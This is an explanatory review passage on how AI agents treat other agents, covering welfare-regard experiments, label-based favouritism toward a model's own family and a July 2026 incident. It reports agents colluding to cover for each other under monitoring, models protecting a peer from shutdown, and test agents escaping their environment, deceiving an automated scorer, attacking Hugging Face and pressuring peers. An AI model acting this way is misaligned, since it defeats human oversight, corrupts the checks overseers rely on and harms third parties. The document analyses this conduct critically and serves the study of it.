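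Even so, the disposition changed with the prompt. In one version, the models were told that they were in an evaluation, that the researchers would run it many times, and that success meant a high average number of credits. Fable then favoured copies of itself over other partners, and Sol and GLM turned mostly to collecting credits. A language model that acts as if it had a concern weight of 0.5 under one prompt may therefore act as if it had almost none under the next, whereas a designer who writes the weight into a utility function can expect it to stay there.

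Perrault and Wilder doubt that their results would carry over to other settings, and present them mainly as an illustration of the method. The environment is obviously artificial. GLM's reasoning mentioned this in 19 per cent of the ordinary trials, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

The researchers could not have read the motives from the models' own accounts either. They checked how much of each change in behaviour came from responses that stated the matching reason, such as reputation when choices were public. For GLM, whose full reasoning they could see, most of the change usually came from such responses, but for Sol, whose developer releases only summaries, several changes hardly showed up in the text. This also weakens the evidence from stated reasons in the public goods game.

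### Regard for other models in everyday work

Perrault and Wilder's agents chose from a menu. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for concern in more realistic work. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm a potential subject of welfare, for its own sake. They tested five models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) in seven settings, and paired each with all five as recipients. The four main settings were these:

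- **Manager:** a subagent submits code and receives insulting comments. The researchers recorded whether the manager comforted it or reported the reviewer.
- **Coworker:** the model's jobs fill a shared computing queue, and another agent arrives that cannot run anything. The model can give up some of its places.
- **Peer:** an agent on a shared message channel writes that it is stuck on a difficult proof.
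- **Researcher:** a user asks the model to build an experiment on another model that might harm the subject's welfare, such as giving it a task that is impossible to complete.

Averaged over the seven settings, Claude Opus 4.8 showed regard 38 per cent of the time and the other models between 27 and 32 per cent. The models differed widely in how they showed it. Claude often offered comfort but less often gave anything up, while GPT did the opposite. Grok almost never offered comfort but was the most likely to give up its places in the queue. In the researcher role, the models sometimes added protections without being asked. In the impossible tasks, Claude gave the subject a way to leave in 29 per cent of cases, GPT in 18 per cent and Gemini in 2 per cent. The study's researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, or are in its fellowship programme.

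A model's role also affected how it treated others. Across Claude, Gemini and GPT, models comforted a subagent in 43 per cent of cases but supported a struggling peer in only 14 per cent. The difference may reflect people's expectation that managers take some responsibility for their subagents.

The researchers then tested Claude under varying conditions. In one test, it had to choose between finishing its own task and helping a peer. It kept to its own task when the peer showed no more than moderate distress, and almost always helped when the distress was high or extreme. In another, it could step in when one agent abused another, but doing so would leave other conversations unchecked. It always stepped in when fewer than three conversations would go unchecked, and did so less often as the number rose towards 200. An agent like Yoshida and Man's, whose own discomfort includes its partner's,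 would also be more likely to help the greater its partner's need, and less likely the more it had to give up to do so.

In experiments on 66 openly available models, Claude raised concerns about a model's welfare more often the more parameters the model had (a rank correlation of 0.86). Once size was accounted for, a model's score on a standard test of ability did not help predict how often Claude raised concerns. Some people would defend this pattern by arguing that a larger model is more likely to have experiences, if any model has them.

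### Favouring their own family

Claude and Gemini treated models from their own family better than others, and Grok treated other Grok models worse. The difference was up to 13 percentage points on average. To find the cause, Cassel and colleagues changed the other model's name as shown to Claude without changing the model itself. Claude responded to the name rather than the actual model. In a resource-sharing task, it shared with GPT-5.5 in 51 per cent of cases when that model was labelled Opus 4.8, and with Opus 4.8 in 15 per cent of cases when that model was labelled GPT-5.5.

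Claude rated Opus and GPT as about equally capable, so a difference in expected competence does not explain the gap. By Perrault and Wilder's reasoning, this is evidence against calculation, though Claude might still trust one label more than the other. Its explanations rarely mentioned identity. It usually said that sharing with a Claude-labeled peer was efficient, and that it kept the resources from other peers because it needed to focus on its task.

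Favouring their own kind can protect caring agents from selfish ones only if they recognise each other by a sign that is hard to copy. A name is easy to copy, so an agent could get more of Claude's resources just by calling itself Claude. The favouritism could also harm the people the agents serve. If a lender's agent gives better terms to customers whose agents come from its own model family, the other customers get worse terms through no fault of their own.

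### Why the regard is only apparent

Cassel and colleagues call the models' welfare regard "apparent" because they measured what the models did and cannot say why they did it. A model that comforts a subagent may have learned to avoid anything that resembles distress, or to follow human manners. One that shares a queue may be extending its habit of helping users, assuming that everyone on the system works towards the same goal, or treating other models as part of itself. A model's account of its own motives may be inaccurate. Nobody knows whether anything is good for a model, or whether kindness or a way to leave would be.

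Claude responds to distress and cost as one would expect if it were concerned for the subject. Its responses to labels and to the user's description of the work fit that explanation less well. It added more protections when the user called an experiment welfare research than when the user called it safety research, although the subject's position was the same. An agent with a settled concern for the subject would have no reason to treat the two differently.

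### When cooperation harms people

Almost every experiment described so far treats cooperation as the result to aim for. That is reasonable when only the agents are affected, but agents can cooperate at other people's expense. Suppose a company uses one agent to check another's work, and the two play the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, where cooperating means covering for each other. If both cooperate, each gets 3 and the company loses 10. With a concern weight of 0.5, both agents will cover for each other, because the formula leaves out the company's loss. The company wants them to report each other, which two selfish agents would do, getting 1 each.

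Several methods for keeping AI under human control rely on one model checking another. Cassel and colleagues also warn that an agent that regards shutdown or monitoring as harm to another agent has a motive to shield it. They cite *Peer Preservation* (2026), in which all eight models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown. In Cassel and colleagues' own experiments, no model secretly sabotaged the research, and the models almost never refused the tasks that the researchers judged most valuable for safety. They add that nobody has yet established a link between regard for another agent's welfare and collusion in current models, and that failures to cooperate can also be dangerous.

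The most serious case so far happened in July 2026, when some agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and two independent organisations published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The main independent source on the agents' reasoning is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they had access to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

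The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that an error in the test had made impossible, and they worked together to find a way to deceive the automatic scorer. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the shared project would be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

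Some agents went further and risked their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the group. Several crashed or ended their own runs as a result. These sacrifices are not clear evidence that altruism outweighed self-interest, because agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. One recruiter told its target that the target had no score left to lose, since it had already seen its answer in a way that the agents believed would disqualify it.

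An agent that will probably fail its own task needs little concern for other agents to volunteer for an experiment that helps them. Suppose it has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and the experiment would end that chance but raise the chances of 100 other agents by 1 percentage point each. On average, it would lose 0.02 passes by volunteering, and the others would gain one pass in total. It will therefore volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than 2 per cent of its own. If it had a 50 per cent chance of passing, it would have to value another agent's pass at more than half of its own.

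Some explanations don't require the agents to care about others. The agents were looking for a method that would work on everyone's task, so an agent that still hoped to pass could help the group for its own benefit. Many were copies of the same model, which makes it easier for them to predict one another and agree on a plan. Such copies might also reason that each does better if they all tend to help. Cassel and colleagues suggest that the agents may have regarded the whole group as themselves, in which case sacrificing for the group was a kind of self-interest. Other commentators suspect that the agents helped from habit, because training in groups had rewarded it.

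METR's investigation cannot show which of these explanations is correct. It did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, and the researchers had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Statements by the agents under study about helping their peers are evidence of a motive, but Perrault and Wilder's results give reason to treat such statements with caution.

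Perrault and Wilder suggest studying copies whose rewards are opposed, so that one can succeed only if the other fails. This could separate some of the explanations for cooperation. Agents that cooperate because they share a goal should stop cooperating, while agents that care about their group for its own sake should continue. Giving the latter competing tasks would not prevent them from working together against the people in charge.
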